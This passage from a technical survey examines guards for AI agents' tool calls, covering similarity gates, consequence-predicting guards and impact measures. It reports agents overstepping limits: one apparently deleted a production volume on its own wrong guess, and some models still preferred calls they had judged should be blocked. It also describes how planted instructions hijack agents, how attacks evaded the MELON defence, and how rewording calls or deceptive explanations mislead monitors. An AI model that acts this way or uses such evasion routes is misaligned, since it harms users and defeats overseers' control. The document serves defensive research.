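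Their cache therefore first sorts questions by how they depend on time. Questions about live conditions skip the cache, and the system replaces "yesterday" with a date. For the rest, it uses embeddings only to find candidates, and a second model scores whether a stored answer fits. In a test with 80 questions, the cache returned 36 stored answers, 9 of them for questions it should have treated as new. It also missed 21 of the 48 questions it could have answered.

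In one of these errors, someone asked for the tonnage readings of two chillers in the first week of December 2020. The cache returned one chiller's percentage load for June 2020, a match the second model had scored at 0.97. Some pairs of questions that differed in equipment, sensor or dates had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Merchant and colleagues conclude that pure semantic caching can't fix this. Their conclusion is convincing when the deciding fact is missing from the text, but less so here, because both questions included the equipment and dates. The second model was also the smallest of its family, and the time filter couldn't parse phrases such as "June 2020". Merchant and colleagues propose comparing details such as equipment and dates exactly before using similarity, but they haven't tested this.

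### Comparing a call with a run that hides the user's task

MELON uses similarity to detect whether an agent is obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, email or file. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that such an agent tends to make the same call whatever the user asked for. Their method has five steps:

1. The agent reads its tool results and proposes a call as usual.
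2. A second run receives the same tool results without the user's task or the agent's earlier actions. It gets a neutral instruction instead, such as to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. The software saves all the tool calls from the second run, because the two runs may reach the planted task at different steps.
4. It turns each call into a short description, embeds the descriptions and compares the agent's proposed call with every saved one.
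5. If any similarity is above 0.8, it stops the agent.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document that contains an instruction to delete the production orders. Both runs then propose call B, and the match stops the agent. If the shop's owner asks for the deletion instead, and the tool results contain no instructions, the second run should propose nothing, so B can go ahead.

MELON can do this without knowing the state because it only checks whether two calls have the same cause. It would therefore miss an agent that deletes a production volume because of its own wrong guess, as the PocketOS agent apparently did, since the second run would have no planted instruction to follow.

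Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases. With GPT-4o, the most effective attack succeeded 51% of the time without a defence and 1% with MELON. But MELON reduced the share of users' tasks the agent completed from 54% to 33% during that attack, and from 80% to 68% with no attack. The second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls. MELON also stopped 9% of harmless tasks. All the stopped tasks told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these tasks real security risks, but a user who wants the to-do list done would consider the blocks mistaken.

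The exact threshold hardly mattered, since attack success stayed between 0.95% and 1.11% for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. This suggests that most pairs in the benchmark were either nearly identical or very different, and that the second run contributed more to the defense than the encoder did. The developers also chose which details to compare. For emails, they used only the recipient, so that two versions of the same attack would match. With a lower threshold, the check may still match a payment to a friend with a payment to an attacker.

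Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON, and 73% of them worked through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. Similarity played no part in those misses because there was no harmful tool call to compare.

They also give a mathematical bound for a version that averages the results of $n$ different neutral instructions. If the average similarity for harmless calls is $\mu$ and the threshold is $\theta$, the probability of a false block is at most

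$$e^{-2n(\theta - \mu)^2}$$

For $\mu = 0.3$, $\theta = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, this is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. (The paper gives 0.00018, which doesn't follow from its formula.) A similar bound applies to missed attacks. But 100 neutral instructions require 100 extra runs, and averaging helps only if the expected scores are on the right side of the threshold. An attack that works through the agent's reply would go undetected in all of those runs.

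### An audit of similarity gates

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined cosine thresholds in software for building agents. A keyword search found 36 possible gates. Frias read the code of 11, and nine were real, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. The audit also covered these components:

| Component | What it decides | Cosine threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A guard in one production system | Does a rewritten instruction still mean the same? | 0.60 |
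| An answer grader in LlamaIndex | Is an answer correct? | 0.80 |
| A semantic cache | Can a stored answer be reused? | 0.80 |
| A duplicate filter in LangChain | Is a document redundant? | 0.95 |

The production guard raises an alarm when the similarity between the old and new instruction falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it, and it accepted all of them. The 56 that changed the meaning all scored at least 0.832, and one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608. A different threshold would barely have helped, because even the best one for the test data gave a balanced accuracy of less than 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of rewrite, so guessing gives 0.5.

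The scores were more misleading for changes in quantity and for changes from "must" to "should" than for negation. Depending on the encoder, the answer grader accepted 43% to 85% of wrong answers, and when two documents disagreed, the duplicate filter discarded one of them 20% to 90% of the time. None of the four test suites that Frias examined for such components included a pair with similar wording and opposite meaning.

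Part of the effect in these results comes from how people write, rather than from encoders failing to recognise a reversed instruction. Reversing an instruction usually takes one or two words, while restating it faithfully often replaces most of them. In Frias's texts, the typical reversal had a word overlap (shared words divided by all the different words in the two texts) of about 0.72 with the original, while a full restatement had only about 0.06. A test that compares reversals with restatements therefore mixes differences in meaning with differences in wording.

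To separate them, Frias wrote four versions of each instruction. For "Never delete the production table", they might look like this:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Never remove the production table | Live customer data has to stay where it is |
| Opposite meaning | Always delete the production table | Go ahead and wipe the live customer data |

Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks, for 18 results. Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a random text with the same meaning (a restatement) scores higher than a random text with the opposite meaning (a reversal). An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every reversal scores higher than every restatement. When the reversals were worded much like the original and the restatements were not, 13 of the 18 results were exactly 0 and none was above 0.04. When the two groups had the same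 word overlap, the results rose to between 0.44 and 0.82.

The most direct test was telling reversals from paraphrases with the same high word overlap. The two best encoders scored between 0.79 and 0.90, while the production guard's encoder stayed at about chance. A reversal moved the embedding less than a restatement in all 180 comparisons with unmatched wording, but more in 29 of 36 with matched wording. Word overlap probably also explains part of Cao's headline result, since a negation keeps nearly every word of a headline and a paraphrase usually doesn't.

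So good encoders do register reversals, which qualifies the case against similarity. But a gate may receive both closely worded and distantly worded texts, and the best thresholds for the two differed by 0.26 in the median case. A gate with one fixed threshold has to use it for both. At the five shipped thresholds that Frias tested, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, with a median of 0.525.

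Tool calls can resemble either test, depending on how the agent writes them. If it always fills in the same form, call B and a harmless call on `shop_test_2` both differ from call A by about one word. A good encoder has a fair chance of ranking the harmless call closer to call A, but an AUROC of 0.90 still means that it gets one comparison in ten wrong. If the agent writes the harmless deletion as a Python script, the wording no longer matches, and the harmful call is again likely to score as more similar to call A.

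Frias also tried to repair the guard. A better encoder didn't help. A rule that accounted for word overlap had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on one set of rewrites, but only 0.53 on a set from a separate writing session. A model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another also did well on the first set and no better than chance on the second. The relation between wording and meaning had changed with the author, so a developer who tested either repair only on the first set would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

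The audit is small, with only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording. One person labelled them, and most of the individual results are too uncertain to rule out chance. The texts are short instructions generated by one model, many of them about software or medicine, and none are tool calls. Frias tested only one production system from end to end. The guard's result of 0 out of 56 is clear for these texts, but the ranking of encoders may not hold for other texts.

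### Similar actions and the facts that separate them

Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, compared similarity with the number of facts about the state or the policy that would have to change to make each wrong action correct. This number is closer to what a guard needs to know. For example, if the right next step is to ask the owner's permission, the number for deleting the table might be one, because deleting it would be correct if the owner had already agreed.

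They then measured the similarity of 5,931 candidate actions to the correct one:

| Distance from being correct | Actions | Median similarity | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 180 | 0.310 | 0.212 to 0.508 |
| Two facts | 120 | 0.333 | 0.206 to 0.492 |
| No change would make it correct | 5,631 | 0.237 | 0.166 to 0.309 |

Actions two facts away were slightly more similar to the correct action than those one fact away, but the ranges overlap so much that it is safer to conclude that similarity didn't distinguish between the two groups. Actions in the third group tended to score lower, though 22% of them still scored above the median for the closer actions.

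The encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is small, and a stronger one might do better, but NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* lists it as the default for NeMo Guardrails.

In a second experiment, Wu and Lim kept similarity fixed and changed the consequences. They gave Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions, 240 decisions with 25 options each, one of which was wrong but tempting. In half of the decisions the tempting option only looked up more information, and in the other half it made an irreversible change. Jev chose correctly about equally often in both cases, 84% and 83% of the time. But it wrongly did something irreversible in 1.7% of decisions when the tempting option was a lookup and in 10% when it was an irreversible change. This difference would not have shown up in the similarity scores or the overall accuracy.

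### Trained guards and changes in writing

A trained language model used as a guard reads the whole call instead of comparing embeddings, but its verdict may still depend on how the agent writes the call.

In *TOOLROSETTA*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested this by rewriting calls without changing what the calls did. They took 1,220 steps from AgentDojo and 718 from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, and used a program to turn each structured call into a line of Python and a shell command. In the shell version, a call such as `reserve_hotel` becomes a text command with the same arguments. The program then converted each version back, and they kept only versions that reproduced the original call exactly. They also made changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding a space, to see how often verdicts changed anyway.

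The table shows how often some of the guards blocked harmless steps in AgentDojo:

| Guard | False blocks with the original call | Change with the shell version |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +30 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +27 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0 |

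The first five are specialised guards, and the other two are general models instructed to act as guards. Four of the five specialised guards blocked many more harmless calls just because of the new form. The Python version caused smaller increases. For the two general models, no error rate changed by more than 3.4 points on either benchmark.

Three of the specialised guards judge whole plans or sequences of steps, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to adapt them to single calls. These three guards did poorly even with the original form. The fairest comparison is between TS-Guard, from Mou and colleagues, and StepGuard, a newer guard from the same group, because both judge single steps. TS-Guard's false-block rate rose from 8% to 29%, while StepGuard's barely changed.

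StepGuard's developers trained it on contrasting examples with the same context but different actions. This should force a guard to pay attention to the action, since the context doesn't distinguish the examples. The training may explain StepGuard's stability, but it doesn't directly teach a guard that two forms of one call are equivalent. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say they can't identify the cause of the stability with only five specialised guards. The input format alone can't explain it, because three of the unstable guards also received the tool and arguments as a separate record.

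Some guards also depended on the agent's explanation of its call. Without that explanation, AgentDoG's false blocks in AgentDojo rose by 12 points. Claude's fell by 3 points, because the explanations in AgentDojo had repeated the attacker's instructions. A guard that relies on the agent's explanations is easier to mislead, like the monitor in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents that accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

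A parser of about forty lines can restore these rewritten calls to their original form before the guard sees them, which removes the effect completely. It wouldn't work for arbitrary programs that an agent writes. It also wouldn't add any facts, so a restored call C would still contain `$SHOP_DB` and not the database it points to. The experiment ran no calls and took its labels from the benchmarks, so it measures whether a guard is consistent, not whether the guard correctly predicts what a call will do.

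A large language model can usually tell that two calls differ. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to label pairs of agent actions as equivalent, contradictory or unclear. Of 343 pairs with the same tool but different arguments, it labelled 93.9% contradictory, which is much better than an encoder that puts such calls close together. The researchers also checked 30 pairs by hand and agreed with the model on 97% of them. Conventional models for detecting contradictions in sentences may not be a substitute, since one agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 42% of tool-call pairs.

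But the label doesn't measure how much the effects differ. Abichandani and colleagues adapted the consequence distance of Ferns and colleagues to measure how consistently an agent behaves, and replaced the difference in reward with these labels. An equivalent pair counts as 0, an unclear one as 0.5 and a contradictory one as 1. Calls A and B, which differ by 9,999 units of harm, would get a distance of 1. Call A and the same deletion in `shop_test_2` might also get a distance of 1, although they differ by almost no harm.

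Runs that reach the same result in different ways also count as disagreeing. If one run books a hotel and then a flight, and another books the flight first, their first two steps count as contradictory even though both end with the hotel and flight booked. This is reasonable for measuring consistency, but a guard would need to know whether the difference matters.

### Where similarity still helps

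Similarity is still useful for finding texts on the same subject. A guard can use it to find relevant rules and past cases in a large collection, as NeMo Guardrails does when it gives the five nearest examples to a language model. Retrieving a few irrelevant rules does little harm if the judge can ignore them, but missing a relevant one can be serious. A guard should therefore apply its most important rules, such as those about deleting customer data, to every call without searching for them.

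A system can also use similarity to send simple decisions to a cheaper model. The closest evidence comes from REFLEX, although it uses the confidence of its cheaper model, Jev, instead of cosine similarity. Jev decides alone when it is confident enough, and a large language model handles the rest. On 100 test tasks, this succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 88% when the large model made every decision, and it used 73% fewer calls to the large model. Jev made 251 decisions alone, and the only invalid one was harmless.

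The advantage was less clear elsewhere. On an outside benchmark of customer service tasks, a cheap language model with help from a stronger one did about as well as REFLEX and cost less. In another test, Jev chose the right function 98% of the time but was right only 52% of the time about whether to call any function at all. This supports using a cheap model to choose between tools and a more careful check to decide whether a call should run.

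A similarity gate can also serve as an extra reason to block. If every call must pass another check anyway, a match with a forbidden call can cause a false block but not a false allow. By the break-even formula used for call C, the gate is worth having if at least 1 in 10,001 of the calls it newly blocks is harmful, or 1 in 201 if a false block causes a loss of 50 units instead of 1. A developer can reduce that loss by sending matches to a person or a slower check instead of rejecting them.

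Frias recommends testing any such gate on pairs that share wording but differ in meaning, and on pairs with the same meaning in different words. For tool calls, the tests should pair A with B and B with D. They should also come from people who didn't build the gate, since Frias's most promising repair failed when the texts came from a separate session.

A call should never be allowed just because it doesn't match a forbidden one. An agent can write the same deletion as a query, a script or a shell command, and an attacker can look for a version that scores just below the similarity threshold. Even a gate that only blocks calls must either block both the harmless and the ruinous case of call C or let both through.

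## Predicting what a call will do before it runs

A *consequence model* predicts what a call will do, so a guard can judge the predicted result instead of the call's wording. Such a guard can treat B and D alike because both lose the same orders. It can also catch a harmless-sounding command such as `prisma migrate diff`, if the model has learned that it empties its scratch database. Recent guards mostly use language models for this prediction, and these learn a lot about how software behaves from their training text.

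### From a proposed call to a verdict

The model takes the proposed call $a$, the context $x$ (the user's request, the earlier steps and whatever the agent has seen of the environment) and the safety rules $P$. It returns

$$(\hat{s}', \hat{V}, \hat{e}) = W(x, a, P)$$

where $\hat{s}'$ is the predicted change of state, usually described in words, $\hat{V}$ is the list of rules the call would break, and $\hat{e}$ is the reason. A gate turns $\hat{V}$ into a risk score and lets the call run if the score is low enough. Otherwise it sends the call back with the reason. The agent then proposes a new call, which goes through the same check.

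Suppose the shop has one rule, that no call may destroy customers' orders without the owner's approval:

| Call | Predicted change | Fact the model still needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The `orders` table disappears from a test database | Whether `shop_test` really is for testing | Allow |
| B | The `orders` table disappears from production | The age of the backup, to predict the size of the loss | Block |
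| C | The `orders` table disappears from some database | The value of `$SHOP_DB` | Undecided |
| D | The table stays but loses every row | The age of the backup, as for B | Block |

For A and B the model relies on the databases' names, so `vega` and `orion` would defeat it unless the context included their roles.

For C, the most likely prediction can lead to the worst decision. If the variable points to production 2% of the time, a model that always predicts the loss of the test table is right 98% of the time, but allowing C on that basis does far more harm on average than blocking it. If the model instead reports a 2% risk, the guard blocks C every time, and so does no better than a guard that reads only the text could.

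The model can predict better only if it has the variable's value. An earlier step may have printed the value, or a state-aware check can read it. The gate can also send C back and require the agent to name the database in the call, which turns C into either A or B. The agent may still choose the wrong database, but the guard can then see which one.

The PocketOS call contained only a volume's identifier, so its effects would have been just as hard to predict. A model's knowledge of a tool can also go out of date, as it would have when Railway started delaying deletions made through its API.

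Researchers usually call these models *world models*, a term from work on programs that learn by practising in a simulated environment. WebDreamer and WMA, both from 2024, use a language model to predict how each possible action will change a web page, according to *SafePred*'s review of earlier work (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The agent then picks the most promising action. These systems were meant to improve task success, not safety. ToolEmu, also from 2024, uses a language model to imitate the tools themselves, so researchers can look for dangerous behavior without running the real tools.

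### SafePred

SafePred is a guard for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Chen and colleagues designed it to protect against delayed harm. In their opening example, an agent gets a project to run by changing the computer's main Python installation, but the change breaks other services that depend on the old version.

SafePred makes two predictions about each action. The short-term prediction describes what will change on the screen, such as a window opening or a file being saved. The long-term prediction covers whether the action advances the task, creates an obstacle that is hard to undo, or departs from the user's goal. Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate a long series of future steps, because errors build up from one step to the next.

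A language model turns safety documents into a structured list of rules, and SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal. SafePred blocks any action with a risk score above 0.7, explains the problem, suggests an alternative and has the agent revise its plan. In one case, an agent was about to run a script that needed an administrator's password. SafePred's model predicted that the agent would type the made-up password "password", and scored the action at 0.8. After the block, the agent waited for the user to enter the real password.

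Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. From OS-Harm they used only the 100 tasks about planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes. From WASP they used 84 tasks in which attackers had planted instructions in web pages. GPT-4o was the agent, and Qwen3-Max made the predictions. HarmonyGuard, the strongest competitor, also used Qwen3-Max but judged only the current step:

| Guard | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: finished the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: finished the task |
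|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but these results provide little evidence about whether it can foresee long-term risks. Chen and colleagues classed all the WASP attacks as short-term risks. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks, and the agent followed the rules in 41 of them without any guard. SafePred and the general safety prompt both raised this to 44, but with the prompt the agent finished only one of those tasks.

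The paper reports a 35.0% success rate for SafePred on the 44 tasks, the same as its rate on all 100 OS-Harm tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35.0%. The paper's other figures imply that the agent finished 11 of the 44 tasks with SafePred, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent.

Much of the improvement may come from SafePred's advice rather than from better recognition of risk. When Chen and colleagues had guards label recorded WASP actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred also blocks actions that are merely useless. It gave the same score, 0.8, to an agent that kept reopening a bookmark window and to an attempt to email task instructions to a stranger. Breaking such loops helps the agent finish, but because a useless action can score as high as a harmful one, the score doesn't show how much damage an action would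 do.

Chen and colleagues analyzed SafePred's failures and found that it failed mainly when the screen contained an attacker's text. The model sometimes treated this text as a general warning and did not separate real risks from harmless context. They blame unclear safety rules, since a model can predict the next state correctly and still fail to classify it correctly as harmful or harmless. They also acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms.

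SafePred used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent and took three times as long, which is about as long as HarmonyGuard took. A smaller version, trained on the larger models' predictions, was nearly as slow. With it, the agent followed the rules in 94% of OS-Harm tasks but finished only 23%. These figures may be too favourable, because the smaller version's training examples also came from OS-Harm.

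### Advisory and binding predictions

SafePred can block an action, while a weaker design only offers the agent a prediction. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared the two designs with having no predictions at all. In the advisory setting, the agent could ask for a prediction and could ignore it. In the binding setting, a gate checked each eligible action and sent risky ones back for revision. The predictions followed SafePred's method, and in the main tests the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

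In office-style digital workflows, each agent got a score out of 100 for staying within the limits on tools, data and information sharing, and another for completing the task:

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: advisory | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.16 |
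| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 85.15 |

Binding predictions improved safety for all four agents, a better result than the paper's title suggests, but they lowered completion for GLM and Terra. Advisory predictions had no consistent effect. They seem to have made Qwen less safe, because its safety also fell, by 5.9 and 4.8 points, when two other models supplied the predictions.

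The binding gate helped much less on simulated household tasks. The share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM and barely changed for the other two. Small differences here are probably noise, since Terra's share fell from 27.5% to 22% in the advisory setting even though it never asked for a prediction.

The agents often didn't ask for predictions, which helps explain the weak advisory results. They asked in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks and in at most 16% of the household ones. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found the same reluctance to ask, which increased with model size or capability. It also found that agents overrode predictions with their own overconfident reasoning. In Zhao and colleagues' digital tasks, the agents nearly always changed their next action after a prediction,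 but the change made an unsafe action safe in at most 20% of cases.

Binding checks raised average token use per digital task from about 135,000 to 850,000, a factor of 6.3, and use per household task by a factor of 3.2. A company could limit this increase by checking only calls that can change something. *DreamGuard* (2026) proposes a more efficient world model, because using a language model to look ahead can add a lot of computation to every action.

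Another approach is to remove dangerous tools before the agent can choose them. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts a guard on the server that supplies the tools. The guard predicts the state after each call and blocks the call if that state would be unsafe. If the state would be safe but risky, the guard hides the tools that could then cause harm. In tests on ToolEmu, this raised the safety score of a GPT-4o agent from 0.42 to 0.99, while its usefulness fell from 0.25 to 0.22. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's usefulness fell more, from 0.54 to 0.42. The guard's training data used ToolEmu's tools, so the guard may do worse with unfamiliar ones.

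Hiding tools wouldn't help much in the orders example. All four calls use the same `run_sql` tool, and an agent without it couldn't count the orders. The shop would first have to split `run_sql` into one tool for reading and another for deleting.

*SeerGuard* (2026) applies consequence prediction to agents that operate phone apps. It screens the user's instruction for harmful requests, then predicts the consequences of each action before the agent takes it.

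### How much harm the models foresee

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately from the agents. They gave seven models the start of a recorded task and asked whether an action would be risky. The action could be the next one or a later one, up to the sixth in digital tasks and the third in household ones. Accuracy was often fairly high even when the models missed many risky actions.

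This happens because most actions are harmless. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 copies of call C, of which 20 reach production. A model that flags 8 of those 20 and raises no false alarms is 98.8% accurate, but its *recall*, the share of harmful calls it catches, is only 40%. The 12 missed calls cause a loss of 120,000 units, an average of 120 over all 1,000 calls, while blocking every call would cause an average loss of 0.98.

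For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, though some curves recovered later and one model stayed fairly steady. They also had trouble identifying the rule that an action would break. Part of the drop is due to the difficulty of the test, since judging whether the third action from now will be risky requires predicting what both the agent and the environment will do. A guard that checks every call just before it runs can avoid some of this prediction, but it still has to predict harm that the call itself causes later, as in the Python example.

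Robot tasks test more directly whether a system adjusts when the same action has a different consequence. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei et al., 2026) uses matched scenes built from the same objects. In the safe scene, a robot can remove a book from a desk without trouble. In the trap scene, the book supports a heavy object, which falls if the robot pulls the book out. In a third scene, the heavy object stands beside the book, so the layout looks unusual but pulling the book out is harmless.

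The tests covered five robot control models and two world models on seven kinds of task. The systems completed 80% to 96% of the tasks in safe scenes, but caused the accident in 79% to 93% of the trap scenes. In the third kind of scene the accident rate was at most 1.4%, so an odd layout alone doesn't explain the accidents. The systems identified the right object every time, and usually took the same action whether or not there was a trap.

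As in call C, the same action has different results in different states, but in these scenes the deciding fact was in the camera image. Ten volunteers who judged 30 of the scenes from pictures were right about 96% of the time, so missing information can't fully explain the robots' failures. Liu and colleagues can't say whether the fault lay in perception, prediction or control. The two world models, which predict what will happen next, caused about as many accidents as the five control models, which have no separate part for predicting consequences.

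Training on consequences helped a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, on pictures of scenes, proposed actions and their results. They then used it as a guard:

| Test | Accidents in trap scenes, without and with the guard | Success in safe scenes, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of five control models | 83% and 7% | 87% and 82% |
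| Physical robots, three control models | 82% and 20% | 59% and 58% |
| Two new hazards absent from the training data | 84% and 24% | 63% and 56% |

Without this training, the accident rate with the same vision-language model was 20% for two of the simulated control models, even with a safety prompt, compared with 7% after training. The results for new hazards are encouraging, although one of the two hazards, an object in the path of a swinging door, resembled one in the training data. A similar guard for databases would need many matched examples in which the same call is harmless in one state and disastrous in another, and each example would have to include the fact that decides the outcome.

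### What agents do with a prediction

Zhao and colleagues next damaged the predictions in the binding setting to see whether their content mattered. The table gives the results for Qwen in the digital workflows:

| Feedback | Verdict used by the gate | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text instead of the explanation | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 |
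| Everything reversed | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a copy | From that run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Unrelated text gave a higher safety score than the real explanation, and reversing the whole prediction gave the highest score. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist even when the model's prediction is not used faithfully.

Four of the five kinds of damage, including the unrelated text, changed only what the agent read and left the risk verdict alone, so the gate could still use that verdict to stop risky actions. The results therefore don't prove that the predictions are worthless. In the reversed case, the gate stopped the actions that the model had rated safe, and the agent completed very little. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a guard can raise the safety score just by blocking harmless actions.

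Qwen completed over 10 points more of its work with real explanations than with unrelated text, presumably because it could tell what to change. When the explanation was empty, unrelated or garbled, GLM's safety score rose but Gemini's fell. The gains in safety therefore seem to come partly from the verdict and partly from the interruption itself. A gate that blocked the same share of actions at random would help separate the two effects, but none was tested.

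Correctly predicting the next step did not prevent all later violations. Running each action in a copy of the environment first, which replaces the prediction with an observed result, did no better than normal predictions for Qwen or GLM, though it raised Gemini's safety score by 10 points.

In one household case, a correct warning did not prevent an unsafe action. An agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the model's output still identified the strip as live, but its risk score was only 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, so the gate let the action through. The final safety check failed.

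A guard can learn to use its own forecasts better. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a single model, Vanguard, to summarise how a task is likely to continue and then use that summary to judge the task's safety. Training rewarded summaries for matching the real continuation and for leading to correct verdicts. Across four benchmarks, the average rate of successful attacks or unsafe outcomes was 7% with Vanguard, 23% with six other defences and 40% with no defence.

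They then removed the forecasts on three of the benchmarks:

| Version of the guard | Attacks or unsafe outcomes | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 7.2% | 68% |
| No forecast when in use | 12.3% | 56% |
| No forecasting in training | 14.9% | 53% |
| Summary of what really happened | 5.2% | 68% |

The content of the forecast clearly mattered here, since a true forecast worked better than a predicted one, and having none was worse. But accuracy wasn't enough. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded the summaries only for matching the real continuation, the rate of unsafe outcomes doubled. Their results fit those of Zhao and colleagues, whose agents had no special training in using predictions. Vanguard's training tasks were simulated, though, and another language model supplied the labels, so its forecasts may be less useful in a real company's systems.

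An agent may also fail to act on its own correct judgment. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave three open-weight models the same situations in two forms, one asking whether to allow or block a proposed call and the other asking the model to choose its next call. In 60 test cases, the proposed call would have worked but broken a stated rule. Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred to make it in 16 of those cases, Mistral-Small-3.2 in 35 and Gemma3-27B in all 60. The researchers measured preference by the probability each model gave to the possible calls, and none of the calls ran.

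Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the model loses information about the danger by the time it chooses. They trained a simple classifier to predict safety from the model's internal activations while it was judging, then applied the classifier to the activations while the model was choosing. The classifier still did clearly better than chance, so the information was still present.

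They then adjusted the activations directly. A change that strongly pushed the verdict towards "block" had 1% to 4% as much effect on the choice of call as a change aimed at the choice itself. Making a model better at recognising unsafe calls may therefore do little to stop it making them. The models tested are smaller than today's leading models, and the leading models may connect judgment and action more closely.

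An external "block" verdict in the prompt did strongly shift all three models away from the forbidden call. This favours a separate guard over an agent that only criticises itself. A binding gate is safer still, because it stops the call even if the agent selects it, but it can't correct a wrong verdict. If the consequence model wrongly resolves `$SHOP_DB` to the test database, the gate will let C run on production.

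## Measuring the size of side effects

A consequence model may correctly predict that call B will remove a production table, but a guard still has to recognise this as harmful. SafePred uses a list of rules to do this, and nobody can list every harm in advance. An *impact measure* replaces the list with a single number for how much an action changes what the agent can still achieve or reach, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. The hope is that most harmful actions cause large changes, so a developer doesn't have to anticipate each harm.

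Researchers developed these measures for reinforcement learning, mostly in small games. They usually subtract the measured value from the agent's reward during training, but a guard could also compare that value with a threshold.

### The first low-impact proposals

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were concerned with very powerful systems that have simple goals. Such a system might filter spam by shutting down the internet. They proposed giving it the utility function

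$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on $u$ but none on $R$, so that success can't make up for an enormous impact.

Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the system on. Let $X$ be the event that it starts. One of their measures describes the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai, and calculates

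$$R = \max_w \, \lvert P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \rvert$$

where $V_w$ is the list of values these facts take in world $w$. The facts don't need to be important, because a system that took over the world would disturb many of them. Another proposal in the paper is closer to later work. It takes a large set of different goals and calculates how much the system's activation matters to any of them.

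A developer could choose $\mu$ by starting with a value so high that the system does nothing, then lowering it until the system becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no safe range in between, so a single step might take the system from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. The paper contains no experiments. Its measures are meant for catastrophes, and the loss of one shop's orders would hardly affect measurements taken in Dhaka or Shanghai.

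### What the agent can still reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact within a particular environment. They first define how easily an agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$\rho(x, y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x, y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x,y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs if it behaves according to $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. The result is 1 if the agent is already at $y$, a little less if $y$ is a few steps away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states:

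$$d(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(b_t, s) - \rho(s_t, s),\, 0\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the current state and $b_t$ is the baseline state.

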